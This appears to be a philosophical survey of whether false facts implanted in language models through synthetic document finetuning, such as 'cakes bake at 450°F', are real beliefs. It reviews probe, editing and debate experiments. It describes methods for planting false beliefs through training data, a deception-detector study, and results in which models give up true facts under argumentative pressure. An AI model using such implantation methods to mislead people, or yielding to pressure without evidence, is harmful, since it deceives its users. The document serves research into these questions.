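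The argument is convincing against relying on probes alone. Slocum and colleagues' ordinary probes gave similar results for prompted and SDF facts, and only challenging the model in conversation showed how different they were. But behaviour can mislead too. In the honey experiment, a model that was only pretending scored 100% on tests of what it said. Friedman and Duede think studying models' internals is worth pursuing, and a representationalist can accept most of what they recommend. If a belief is a representation with a certain role, watching the model in varied situations is one way to find out what role the representation has.

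### Evidence that would settle the matter for one fact

For the cake fact, a convincing experiment would start with a probe trained on true and false statements unrelated to food. With no mention of 450°F elsewhere in the prompt, the probe should classify the 450°F claim as true and the 350°F claim as false. These labels should stay the same when the experimenter rewords the claims and reverse when the experimenter negates them. The experimenter would then change the model's activations so that it represents the 450°F claim as false. If the model had believed the claim, its recipes, oven software and maintenance estimates should all shift towards 350°F. If only its answers to true-or-false questions changed, that would suggest the representation encodes just how to answer such questions.

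The experiment should also rule out supposition and acceptance. Researchers could train a second model on the same number of documents, but with the 450°F world presented as fiction. If both models represented the claim in the same way, that would be strong evidence against belief. The representation should also persist when a wrong temperature would have bad consequences and when nobody has asked the model to pretend.

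It would also help to compare implanted facts with the false beliefs that models pick up in ordinary pretraining from misconceptions many writers share. Adversarial probes compare implanted falsehoods with truths, but a false belief needn't look exactly like a true one. If the cake fact looked like one of those ordinary false beliefs, an adversarial probe's ability to tell it from the truth would matter much less.

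## The view that a belief must answer to evidence

Probes and steering can show what an implanted fact is like after training. On evidence-based accounts of belief, its upstream role also matters, so a state with no suitable connection to evidence isn't a belief, even if it shapes every recipe the model writes and every probe classifies it as true.

An account of this kind may require that the believer acquired the state in the right way, or that the believer can revise it in response to contrary evidence. Suppose a baker gets the 450°F figure from a dream but drops it after her first burnt cake. She meets only the requirement about revision. Another baker, who gets the figure from a respected textbook and keeps it through a thousand burnt cakes, meets only the requirement about formation. SDF raises doubts on both counts, since developers write documents they know to be false and hope the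 implanted claim will survive challenge.

### Swampman and the hypnotised baker

In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), Donald Davidson imagined that lightning destroys his body in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree nearby into an exact copy of him. The copy, Swampman, goes home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy articles. Davidson held that Swampman means nothing by the sounds it makes and has no thoughts, because it never learned any words and never met the people it appears to recognise.

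Many philosophers find this hard to accept, since Swampman could bake a cake as well as Davidson could and explain each step. But even if Davidson was right, his argument is about what gives thoughts their content, and it is a weak objection to counting implanted facts in particular as beliefs. A language model's words for cakes and ovens have a history in pretraining text, much of it by people who had baked. SDF changes what the model holds about cakes, but the words keep that history. If the history isn't enough to give them meaning, then the objection applies to the model's 350°F figure as much as to its 450°F one.

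Hypnosis is a closer comparison. Suppose a hypnotist convinces a baker that cakes need 450°F, and she forgets the session. She knows what cakes and ovens are, but she has no good reason for her opinion. We would naturally say that the hypnotist gave her a false and unjustified belief. Calling it unjustified presupposes that it is a belief, because nobody would criticise a craving in that way. If the hypnotist instead made her turn the dial to 450°F whenever she heard a cue word, with no idea why, that would look more like a compulsion. Both states have the same origin, so the difference must lie in what each state does and what would change it.

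Helton rejects the requirement that beliefs come from a capacity to form them on good evidence. According to one theory in psychology, people believe by default any idea they entertain, whether or not anything supports it. If that theory is right, the requirement might imply that humans have few beliefs or none, which Helton takes to be absurd. A similar worry applies to language models. Pretraining and SDF reduce the same loss, which has no term for truth, so a rule that excludes the 450°F figure because of how training produced it would probably exclude the 350°F figure too.

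### What nobody can change

Helton argues that a state is a belief only if you are able to revise it in response to contrary evidence. If you believe something and have strong evidence against it, which nothing else you know cancels out, rationality obliges you to revise the belief. You can only be obliged to revise a state if you are able to, given the psychological mechanisms and skills you already have. So a state you can't revise in response to such evidence is something other than a belief, perhaps a supposition or a pretence.

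Revising can mean dropping the state, suspending it or holding it less strongly. It can be involuntary, like recognising a friend's voice. People also don't have to be good at revising for the argument to hold. A football fan who explains away every defeat still believes in his team if he could take the defeats seriously with his existing mental abilities.

Helton accepts the view's uncomfortable consequence that someone might sincerely endorse a claim, act on it and draw conclusions from it, yet not believe it, because no evidence could change her mind. The stubborn cake model described earlier would be in this position if it were unable to revise its claim in response to evidence. A critic can deny that being obliged to revise a belief implies being able to. We call fanatics irrational without checking whether they can change their minds, which suggests that people can violate a standard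 they are unable to meet.

Levy's *Belief and the failure to act or infer* describes the philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen's distinction between two kinds of what people ordinarily call belief. Factual beliefs respond to evidence and guide action and inference whenever they are relevant. "Credences", which here doesn't mean degrees of confidence, signal loyalty to a group and express its values. They don't respond to evidence, they operate only in certain settings, and they stop guiding behaviour when accuracy matters. If a model recited 450°F in conversations about baking but wrote 350°F into the software of a real oven, its 450°F claim would be much like a credence, apart from the loyalty. The tests in which SDF models kept to a false fact despite the risk of harm are evidence against this description for plausible facts, but not for the cake fact.

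Levy doubts that there are two kinds of belief here. People resist evidence largely because they got the belief from sources they trust more than the person arguing with them. That is often sensible. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to show that it hides no prize, and the contestant may then switch. When the columnist Marilyn vos Savant wrote that switching wins two times in three, more than 10,000 readers, some with PhDs in mathematics, sent letters deriding her. She was right, and Levy points out that her critics had all the evidence in front of them and should still have deferred to her. By the same reasoning, a model that has processed thousands of documents by apparent experts on baking may be right to discount one user who disagrees. But this defence works only if the model gives experts' testimony more weight than other people's.

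### Delusions and hidden capacities

Delusions are the hardest human case for any view that ties belief to evidence. People with the Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced their partner, even when the supposed impostor remembers everything the couple have done together. Some philosophers infer that delusions can't be beliefs. Others think delusions plainly are beliefs, partly because people act on them. In one review of 260 Capgras patients, 18% had attacked the partner. These philosophers infer that belief doesn't have to respond to evidence at all.

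Flores (2021), in *Delusional Evidence-Responsiveness*, rejects the premise, shared by both sides, that people with delusions can't respond to evidence about them. Someone can have a capacity without using it successfully most of the time. A runner who can cover ten kilometres in under 40 minutes may do so only when rested, uninjured and trying hard. Similarly, people with delusions may have the ability to respond to counter-evidence, but strange perceptual experiences, motives and cognitive biases mask it. Delusions can then be beliefs even if belief requires a capacity to update rationally, which is how Flores states the general constraint. *Resistant beliefs, responsive believers*, a related paper listed on PhilPeople, makes the same case for ordinary stubborn beliefs.

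This weakens the requirement considerably. A cake model could fail to give up 450°F in every test so far and still have the capacity to do so. But researchers can't assume that capacity whenever a model fails, because then no result could count against the claim that the model has it. As with the runner, they need to find conditions in which the model succeeds.

### Why one edit leaves so much open

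Rational revision also involves more than replacing one sentence with another. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) treat knowledge editing as what philosophers call belief revision, and argue that a typical edit doesn't contain enough information to determine how a rational reviser should respond. Suppose you learn that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They might both be American, both Canadian or both from somewhere else, and there is no accepted method for deciding how likely each possibility is.

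An edit also comes without a source. A person who hears that the Space Needle is in London can consider who said so and why, but an editing algorithm usually receives only the prompt and the new answer. The cake fact could mean that ovens have changed, that flour has changed, or that every cookbook was wrong all along, and each has different consequences. Unlike a one-line AlphaEdit instruction, the detailed description behind an SDF corpus can specify which explanation is meant.

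Hase and colleagues also see no obvious reason why editing a model should trigger rational revision. Pretraining teaches the model to predict a fixed body of text, and never requires it to adjust its other opinions in response to new information. Editing only adds a few more steps of the same training.

Their standard for rational revision is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis $H$ after some evidence $E$:

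$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E \mid H)\,P(H) + P(E \mid \lnot H)\,P(\lnot H)}$$

Here $\lnot H$ means that $H$ is false. Let $H$ be the claim that cakes bake best at 450°F, and let $W$ be the claim that most bakery ovens wear out within ten years. Suppose a reasoner gives $H$ a 10% chance of being true, and gives $W$ an 80% chance if $H$ is true and a 30% chance if $H$ is false. The probability of $W$ is then $0.10 \times 0.80 + 0.90 \times 0.30 = 0.35$.

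Next, the reasoner finds a baking manual that recommends 450°F. It judges that a manual would do so with probability 0.90 if $H$ were true and 0.05 if it were false. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{0.90 \times 0.10}{0.90 \times 0.10 + 0.05 \times 0.90} \approx 0.67$$

If the manual is evidence about oven wear only through baking temperature, the probability of $W$ should rise too, to $0.67 \times 0.80 + 0.33 \times 0.30 \approx 0.63$. An edit that raised the probability of $H$ to 0.67 and left that of $W$ at 0.35 would change one opinion but not the other, which depends on it.

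The reasoner then bakes a cake at 450°F and it burns. Suppose the chance of burning was 0.10 if $H$ is true and 0.80 if it is false. Then $H$ falls to 0.20 and $W$ to 0.40. The rule also shows why sources matter. If the publisher would have printed 450°F whether or not it was true, the two likelihoods are equal, the fraction reduces to the starting value of 0.10, and the manual shouldn't change the reasoner's belief.

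### An edited model beside an ideal reasoner

Hase and colleagues built a small world in which they could calculate the right answers exactly. They took people, places and other entities from Wikidata, an online database of facts, and generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences about them. They linked some of the facts so that, for example, where someone studied made certain occupations more likely. They then trained a model with 83 million weights from scratch on these sentences, and it memorised over 90% of about 100,000 facts.

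For comparison, they fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences by counting. Its probability for a person's occupation is a sum over the places $u$ where that person might have studied:

$$P(\text{occupation}) = \sum_u P(\text{occupation} \mid u)\,P(u)$$

This is the same calculation as for oven wear. They then changed one fact at a time in the language model, using a rank-one update that earlier work had found competitive with ROME. They gave the Bayesian model the same fact as strong new evidence. They prepared 5,000 test cases.

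The edits took hold almost perfectly. But when the new fact should also have changed the answer to a linked question, the edited model gave the right new answer only 1% of the time. One edit changed where Grace Stone Coates had studied. The Bayesian model then gave politician as her most likely occupation, while the language model still gave Hollywood producer. The language model also didn't label the new sentence about her education as "true".

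The language model was tiny and had never learned what words such as "not" and "or" mean, so Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger one might do better. They also made each edit with a single sentence, and the tests of generality showed that facts implanted with SDF generalize much further.

### Learning from documents marked as false

Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model trained on synthetic documents takes account of how trustworthy they are. They had Claude rewrite their finished documents in several ways. One version attributed the false claims to well-known people and institutions, another attributed them to invented but believable ones, and a third named nobody and removed every sign of authority. The models took up the claims about equally well from all three. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened the effect on some tests, but it also changed the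 documents more thoroughly, so the cause is uncertain.

This weakens the defence that seemed to follow from Levy's argument. If the model learns no more from a respected institute than from text with no named source, its later resistance to a user is hard to describe as deference to experts.

Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every training document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A stronger version also listed the false claims. Surprisingly, neither notice did much to protect the models, except against egregious facts. Yet when asked whether such documents were trustworthy, the models easily spotted the notice and recognised the contents as false. They evidently could judge the source, but training either didn't engage that ability or implanted the claims despite it.

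A Bayesian who reads a document labelled as false should find its claim no more probable than before. The notices did help for some claims, including the cake fact, so they have some effect on training. If people believe by default what they entertain, they have a similar weakness, though most adults can read a labelled hoax without believing it.

Training a model to pretend in conversations gave a very different result, because the model went back to the truth when the instruction to pretend was removed. When Slocum and colleagues put the instruction at the top of documents instead, it kept egregious false facts from taking hold but only weakened the others. They suggest that training on conversations changes how the model plays a role and leaves its ordinary truthful behaviour alone. If so, whether a falsehood sticks depends more on the role the model plays during training than on what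 it could work out about the falsehood's source, so the model is hardly responding to evidence.

Repetition also seems to matter. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of training steps fixed but used fewer distinct documents, so the model trained on the same ones many times. For the more plausible facts, this worked as well as using fresh documents, even though a reasoner gets no new evidence from rereading the same document. But for one egregious fact, about code reviewers skipping certain comments, cutting the number of documents from 40,000 to 2,000 lowered the rate of belief from 80% to 50%.

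The process does resemble rational updating in one respect. Facts to which the model assigns a low probability take more documents to implant and are more likely to fail, just as a claim with a low prior probability needs stronger evidence. Hase and colleagues also mention experiments in which models learned more from data that helped them predict later data, so models may be somewhat sensitive to reliability. Slocum and colleagues tested for that sensitivity with their rewritten documents and found little.

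### What happens to neighbouring beliefs

An independent researcher tested how far an implanted fact changes a model's other opinions in a forum post, *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*. The researcher trained two Llama 3 models, with 3 billion and 8 billion weights, on each of three false facts, including the cake fact. A truth probe then scored statements from 0 to 1 before and after training. Besides the target itself, these included 20 statements that each fact should make more likely, and the negations of those statements. The average scores for the cake fact were:

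| Statements | 3B before | 3B change | 8B before | 8B change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The implanted fact | 0.27 | +0.53 | 0.09 | +0.38 |
| Statements it makes more likely | 0.48 | +0.27 | 0.47 | −0.02 |
| Negations of those statements | 0.40 | −0.06 | 0.40 | −0.05 |

In the smaller model, the change spread to related statements, as it should. In the larger model, the change affected the fact but barely affected its consequences, which is closer to the pattern Hase and colleagues found. The change spread more in the larger model with another false fact, that the results of arithmetic depend on where you are, for which related statements rose by 0.16. The smaller model's changes were less precise because they also affected unrelated statements.

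The researcher also found that, among related statements, scores that started near 0 or 1 moved more than those that started near 0.5, and mostly towards the middle. This differs from what Bayes' rule predicts. For example, evidence that is four times as likely if a statement is true as if it is false raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.80, but a probability of 0.05 only to 0.17. The comparison is rough, since the fact may bear more strongly on some statements than on others.

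A probe score isn't quite a degree of belief, either. After the larger model was trained on the cake fact, the average gap between its probe scores for plainly true and plainly false statements shrank from 0.88 to 0.78, so the probe had become worse at telling them apart. The false content may not be the cause, since training on mathematics problems narrowed the gap to 0.75. The researcher had suspected it because training on two sets of ordinary conversations left the gap nearly unchanged. The study used only 20 related statements per fact and two small models, so its results are best taken as a warning that a model can accept a claim without adjusting related opinions.

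These findings are compatible with Slocum and colleagues' finding that improbable facts are harder to implant. Their study measured the implanted fact itself, mostly in a larger model's written output, while the forum post describes a pattern in statements that the training never targeted.

### Trying to talk a model out of it

Slocum and colleagues' warning about false training only slightly lowered the rate of belief in SDF models. In the four-turn debates, Claude 4 Sonnet pointed out contradictions. One model had learned the false claim that the Kansas abortion amendment narrowly passed. Claude 4 Sonnet objected that such a close vote could hardly have had such immediate legal effects, and the model answered with details about rural turnout from its invented history.

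When Slocum and colleagues asked the same model to find what was false in a passage about the vote, it questioned the status of a six-week abortion ban but not the result. SDF models usually missed the central falsehood in this test, except on the least plausible facts. They did somewhat better when told that another model had written the passage. When the researchers showed them outside facts that contradicted the implanted one, the models often replied that the matter needed a "nuanced understanding" and kept both claims.

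Slocum and colleagues implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a model that can reason in writing before it answers, and told it to look for contradictions and question its own knowledge. They varied the length of the reasoning in four ways, such as setting the number of steps or fixing an exact budget of tokens, up to about 1,200, but none consistently lowered the rate of belief. The model switched between the true claim and the false one in at most 10% of its reasoning. These switches tended to be towards the truth when the implanted fact was egregiously false, but towards the falsehood when it was plausible. In one answer about cakes, the model wrote that 350°F was common advice but still answered 450°F.

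The limit of 1,200 tokens is low for a reasoning model, but Qwen had started to repeat itself by that point. Slocum and colleagues suspect that reasoning training gives models no incentive to criticise claims they firmly hold. In Flores's terms, this lack of incentive would mask the capacity to revise, and better training might remove the mask.

One kind of challenge did substantially lower the model's rate of belief in the implanted falsehood. Slocum and colleagues had the model appear to run a web search that returned a full description of the true facts. But when they gave the unaltered model search results that supported the *false* version, its belief in the falsehood rose by a comparable amount for most kinds of fact. The first result therefore may not show a capacity for revision. Slocum and colleagues conclude that models are very sensitive to authoritative text in the prompt, whether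 it is true or false. System prompts had the least influence and web pages the most. Users fell in between, depending on how much authority they claimed.

Giving weight to a detailed web page is reasonable, and people often do it. But the experiment can't distinguish a model that weighs evidence from one that goes along with the most official-looking text in its context.

A model's weights don't change during a conversation, so the next user gets the 450°F figure again, however good the last user's evidence was. On a strict reading of Helton's condition, nothing stored in a model with fixed weights would then count as a belief, including the capital of France. A defender of model beliefs could reply that the believer is the agent in a single conversation, as Goldstein proposes, or that further training is one way a model revises what it has stored. On either reply, implanted and ordinary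 facts have the same status.

### How ordinary beliefs hold up

We can only tell whether an implanted fact is unusually firm by comparing it with facts that models learned in the usual way. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested five such facts: that the Earth is round, that the Moon landings happened, that Madrid is the capital of Spain, that evolution is true and that 2 + 2 = 4. They chose these because giving them up should force changes to many other beliefs.

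Sokol and colleagues challenged each model in a planned sequence. In some challenges they appealed to friendship and trust, and in others they argued that a model which only repeats its training data can't really know anything. Later they used the model's earlier concessions against it or criticised its style of arguing. They offered no evidence about the Earth, Spain or arithmetic. They counted it as a failure if the model endorsed the false claim or openly suspended judgement.

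All eight models available in October 2025 eventually gave way, typically within three to eight turns. Eight successors, tested in February 2026, held out longer. Some rejected the appeals to friendship that had worked on the older models, but Sokol and colleagues still shifted every one. These models tended to grant an abstract point first, such as that their confidence only reflects their training data, and then extended that concession to the fact in question. At the point where each gave way, it could have admitted that it had no answer to the argument and kept the belief anyway, as a person might with a clever proof that motion is impossible, but none did.

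The studies don't show that models hold "cakes bake at 450°F" more firmly than "2 + 2 = 4". They used different models, and Slocum and colleagues stopped their debates after four turns. Sokol and colleagues counted a failure if it occurred in any of five runs, even if the model only suspended judgement, whereas Slocum and colleagues averaged over answers and left out ambiguous ones. The core-beliefs study also didn't compare core beliefs with less central facts, or models with people, and some of the models may have been humouring the user.

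Still, if models will give up basic arithmetic without any evidence against it, as in these results, then a model that abandons an implanted fact under pressure in a long argument may be treating that fact just as it treats everything else.

### Telling firmness from insensitivity

The measure of belief depth gives a fact a higher score if it survives a challenge. That makes sense if the alternative is a prompted model that drops the fact as soon as it is questioned, and developers who use implanted facts for safety also want them to last. But on an evidence-based account, a fact should survive only weak challenges. A model that kept to 450°F despite any amount of good evidence against it would get a perfect score for robustness but, on Helton's view, might not have a belief. Even Schwitzgebel's stability condition makes an exception for new evidence.

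A firm believer and an insensitive one can look the same for quite a while. Bayes' rule has a simpler form if we use odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\lnot H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\lnot H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \lnot H)}$$

Suppose the cake model is 98% sure of 450°F, which means odds of 49 to 1. With the figures used earlier, each burnt cake divides the odds by eight. If the burnt cakes are independent evidence, an ideal reasoner's confidence should drop to 86% after the first, 43% after the second and 9% after the third. An insensitive model would stay at 98%. After one cake, the ideal reasoner and the insensitive model would both still recommend 450°F, so a test that records only the recommended temperature would miss the difference.

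A better test would measure the model's confidence while varying the strength of the evidence and the amount of social pressure separately. A user who types "Are you sure?" ten times has given no evidence that the model is wrong, so if the model firmly believes the claim, its confidence should hardly change. Contrary reports from a test kitchen should lower its confidence, and more reports should lower it further. The testers should run the same trials on the 350°F figure in an unaltered model and on a common misconception from pretraining, because the fair comparison is with how that kind of model treats its other beliefs.

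The test would also need to rule out that the model simply defers to the latest text, which the web-search experiment could not do. One way is to write two versions of the kitchen's report. Both say that a hundred cakes burned at a setting of 450°F, but the second adds that the thermostat was faulty and the oven was really at 550°F. A model that weighs evidence should lose confidence after the first report but very little after the second. A model that defers to any report of burnt cakes will change its answer after either one.

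To find out whether the stored fact can change, developers could train two copies of the cake model, one on each kind of report, and then ask both about cakes in a fresh conversation. If the training responded to evidence, only the copy trained on the report with the sound thermostat would go back to answering 350°F. But models learn plausible claims even from documents that declare them false, so it wouldn't be surprising if both copies did.

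## The view that a language model has no beliefs to implant

Testing how a model holds an implanted fact makes sense only if a model can hold anything as true, and many philosophers and computer scientists deny this. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a common sceptical view on which crediting a model with beliefs is a category error, because a model isn't the kind of thing that can have them. A milder version treats talk of a model's beliefs as a useful fiction. On either version, SDF can't make a model believe that cakes bake at 450°F, and the model never believed that they bake at 350°F.

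### Words without a world

If you give a model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was", it may continue with "Neil Armstrong". *Talking about Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2024) argues that you have really asked which words are likely to come next, given how words are distributed in a vast body of human text. The same is true if you give it "Twinkle, twinkle", or ask where Frodo went after the ring was destroyed. To a human reader, the answer about Armstrong is true of the real world, the one about Frodo is true only of a novel, and "little star" is just how the rhyme goes, but the model does the same thing each time. Knowing that "little" tends to follow "Twinkle, twinkle" isn't knowing that anything is the case, and by the same reasoning, neither is knowing that "350" tends to follow "bake the cake at".

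People can check what they say against something outside the conversation, as when a baker looks in the oven, asks a colleague or consults a book. Shanahan holds that a state counts as a belief about the shared world only if its owner can update beliefs appropriately in light of evidence from that world. This resembles Helton's requirement that a particular state be open to revision, but Shanahan's is a condition for a system to have any beliefs at all.

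He distinguishes the bare model from the larger system around it, and grants that "belief" becomes less misleading when the system can consult outside sources, see, or act through a robot. One of his examples is a system that regularly consults a trustworthy website and uses the results to correct its model by knowledge editing. Developers who edit in the cake fact use the same kind of technique, but they replace a figure that bakers have tested with one that has no evidence behind it.

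Millière and Buckner reject the inference from the fact that a model was trained to predict tokens to the conclusion that it does nothing else. They call this inference the redescription fallacy. They also think the model is indirectly linked to the world, because people who dealt with the world wrote its training text. Later training on human ratings may strengthen that link by favouring factually accurate answers. Shanahan thinks such training slightly skews the distribution, so that the model now predicts words the raters would approve of.

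The dispute is over whether a believer must have direct contact with the world or can rely on people who do. Most of what anyone believes about ancient Rome comes from texts, so relying on others can't always rule out belief. But a historian can check many other things in person. Shanahan posted the first version of his paper in 2022, and his objection is weaker against assistants that search the web or run programs and read the results. It still applies to a model answering only from its weights, which is how researchers usually test implanted facts. Access to a search tool is not enough by itself to answer the objection, since Slocum and colleagues' models moved towards whatever a simulated search returned, true or false.

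### Belief as something felt

Schwitzgebel's 2002 account of belief includes dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as surprise. A stricter view holds that belief requires conscious experience, because a person believes something only if it seems true to them. On this view, if nothing ever seems true to a language model, it has no beliefs.

The best argument for this view comes from the case of an actor who never drops the part. If he didn't privately think the line was false, it is hard to see what would make saying it a performance, which suggests that conscious judgement is what distinguishes performing from believing.

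People keep their beliefs while asleep, so a view that ties belief to conscious experience can require only the capacity for that experience. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that few theories of belief require an accompanying conscious state. They argue that if we met an advanced alien species, we could plausibly know that the aliens had beliefs without being sure that they were conscious. They also think it is an open question whether some AI systems are conscious. On one theory, a state is conscious when a system broadcasts it to many of its parts, and some AI systems may already do something like this.

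No probe or debate will settle whether a language model is conscious, so someone who thinks belief requires consciousness can accept every result about implanted facts and still deny that any of them is a belief. But the requirement rules out a baking temperature of 350°F, which the model learned in ordinary training, on the same grounds as the implanted 450°F. It therefore gives no reason to regard implanted facts as less like beliefs than anything else the model has learned.

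### Quasi-belief

Chalmers (2025), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, proposes the term "quasi-belief" for discussing what models do without settling these disputes. A system quasi-believes P if its behaviour can be interpreted, by suitable standards, as that of something that believes P. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers uses the definition only for the new term. A developer can therefore report that the altered model quasi-believes cakes bake at 450°F without contradicting Shanahan.

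Chalmers admits that a system needs little to have quasi-beliefs. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that ELIZA, a very basic 1960s chatbot, could have quasi-beliefs too, and that we will eventually need to know whether a model has real beliefs.

The term "quasi-belief" is enough for many purposes. Anyone deciding whether to trust the cake model's recipes needs to know only what it quasi-believes. But the term leaves out internal representation as well as consciousness. Two models that behave the same way have the same quasi-beliefs even if only one represents the 450°F claim, and that difference matters to a representationalist. The term is also of little help with moral questions, where it matters whether the model is conscious.

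### Too changeable to believe anything

Congdon's other objection applies even to quasi-beliefs. If he tells a model to act as a villain, its apparent opinions reverse at once. He argues that anything a single prompt can reverse is better described as a context-dependent prediction than as a psychological state. Millière and Buckner likewise report that the instability of models' answers across prompts counts against their having stable, belief-like states.

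Smolin and Wilder tested the part of this objection that concerns how models behave. In their experiment on kidney screening, Werewolf and social science forecasts, one hidden number per case predicted a strong model's 16 responses well. Twelve of those responses bear directly on instability, because the prompt presents each of four decisions in three different ways.

In a Werewolf case, for instance, the prompt might tell the model to accuse a player if the chance that the player is the werewolf exceeds one third. It might instead state that missing a werewolf is twice as costly as accusing an innocent player. Or it might offer a bet that wins two points if the player is the werewolf and loses one point otherwise. With $z$ as the probability that the player is the werewolf, a bet that wins $r$ points or loses one is worth taking when

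$$rz - (1 - z) > 0, \qquad \text{that is, when} \quad z > \frac{1}{r+1}$$

For $r = 2$, the threshold is one third, so all three versions call for the same choice. Smolin and Wilder also used $r = 4$, 9 and 19, which lower the threshold to 20%, 10% and 5%.

Weaker models often needed to be more confident to take a bet than to make an equivalent decision described another way. This effect largely disappeared in the strongest models.

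Smolin and Wilder then made the prediction harder. They fitted their equations to two of the domains and two of the wordings, and predicted decisions in the remaining domain under the remaining wording. For this they assumed

$$\log\frac{\Pr(a=1\mid z)}{1-\Pr(a=1\mid z)} = \alpha + \beta\left[\log\frac{z}{1-z} - \log\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}\right]$$

where $a = 1$ means that the model acts, $\tau$ is the threshold that the instructions imply, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same for every wording. With $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 2$, for example, a model that puts the chance at 50% when the threshold is one third should act 80% of the time, whether the prompt mentions costs or bets. For the most capable models these predictions remained highly accurate, while for weaker ones they were clearly worse than before.

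In the best models, one plainly stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses combined. Asking such a model how sure it is about 450°F may therefore be a fair measure of its opinion, although nobody has checked this for implanted facts.

Smolin and Wilder claim only that describing models as having beliefs helps to predict what they do. They write that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the results are evidence of belief. They also studied only one-off decisions about a single unknown, and they varied the question but not the model's role. A model that answered coherently both as a helpful assistant and as a villain with the opposite opinions would pass the test in both roles. The experiment therefore shows that a strong model can keep to one opinion across many questions, but it does not explain Congdon's villain.

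### Who would the believer be?

Whether the villain prompt changes any beliefs depends on what is supposed to hold them. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) compares several candidates. One is the model itself, meaning the weights and the design of the network. Chalmers rejects this because the weights are an abstract object that doesn't change during a conversation, and because the same weights produce very different behaviour in different contexts. A particular computer is also a poor candidate, since one machine may process many conversations at once and several machines may share one conversation.

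The remaining candidates for the believer are tied to the conversation. Chalmers favours the thread, which continues even if the service switches to another model halfway through. Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance, their term for one model running on one conversation. They argue that a new model has to reread the transcript and build its own internal states, so it is a new mind. In the cake example, if a service switches from the SDF model to an unaltered one, the conversation loses the 450°F figure except where it is already in the transcript. On the thread view, the same believer has lost a belief without encountering any evidence, whereas on the virtual-instance view, a new believer who never had that belief has replaced the first.

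Jonathan Birch thinks that no lasting believer exists in a language model, because too little beyond the transcript connects one step of the computation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention carries far more between steps than the transcript does. When Llama 3 70B predicts the token after the first hundred, it draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier positions (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, for 100 positions), and each link carries 128 numbers. The size of this flow undermines the claim that only the text connects the steps, though it doesn't prove that the flow carries beliefs.

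The last candidate for the believer is a character, or persona, such as the helpful assistant that developers train a model to play. Beckmann and Butlin take seriously both the view that the believer is the character in a single conversation and the view that it is the same character across all the conversations in which the model plays it.

These answers lead to different conclusions about whether a prompted fact can be a belief. If the believer is the model, it can't, because prompting doesn't change the weights. Prompting's high scores on tests of generality would then reveal a fault in the tests. If the believer is something that belongs to the conversation, a prompted fact may be a real belief, acquired by being told. An SDF fact differs because it is available from the start of every conversation, as a memory would be.

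Smolin and Wilder offer a way to measure how much of a model's opinion comes from its weights and how much from the particular conversation. They had two models reason about each case five separate times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from which piece of reasoning the model had written. So a model with the same weights can reach different opinions in different conversations, though the opinions are similar enough that one helps predict another. Nobody has run this test on implanted facts. If SDF stores 450°F as firmly as ordinary training stored 350°F, answers about either temperature should vary little from one piece of reasoning to the next.

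If the believer is a character, it matters whether playing one changes what the model represents as true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, including Darwin. They used a truth probe to score claims that are false but that the character would have accepted, such as that the aether transmits light. A score of 0 was the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. They also put each claim in the model's mouth, challenged it, and separately checked whether the model would reason from it. Prompting changed what the model said but had little effect on the probe. The results of three kinds of further training were:

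| Training | Shift in probe score | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 question-and-answer pairs in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Fuller character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Training that causes emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The fuller training started from a written description of the character's outlook and included the character's reflections on itself. The last row is only roughly comparable, because the misaligned model's figures come from different statements and its probe score is for falsehoods such as denials of historical atrocities. Still, the first row shows that changing a model's weights need not affect it more deeply than a prompt does. This fits Slocum and colleagues' results for models trained to pretend.

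One answer to Congdon, suggested by Sturgeon and colleagues' results, is that the villain's opinions are mostly performance and the model keeps its own representation of the facts. But Beckmann and Butlin cite work by Lampinen and colleagues in which the internal direction for truth depended on the persona. Even in Sturgeon and colleagues' data, the falsehoods that a character would accept scored higher relative to other falsehoods after prompting, for all 15 characters. Slocum and colleagues' prompts also made many implanted facts register as true. Their results may differ from Sturgeon and colleagues' partly because their prompts argued for one specific claim, whereas a prompt to be Darwin leaves the model to work out what Darwin thought about the aether.

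How plausible the prompt is may matter too. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and found it very hard to convince it otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen, or assigning it a much less plausible identity, did not have the same effect. One sentence telling it to stop roleplaying was almost always enough to make it drop an elaborate fictional role, such as a secret agent guarding a bunker. They conclude that some prompts may really change what a model believes. A prompt about 450°F ovens seems more likely to work like the secret agent's role, because it conflicts with so much of what the model has learned.

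### From belief to wellbeing

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that some AI systems may have wellbeing, meaning that things can go better or worse for them, because they have beliefs and desires. Their main examples are language agents, programs that combine a language model with a written memory of what the agent has observed and wants. In a simulated town called Smallville, one agent had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party and invited every resident. If wellbeing consists in getting what you want, that agent was better off when the party came together. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are less sure about language models on their own, whose desires may not be stable enough.

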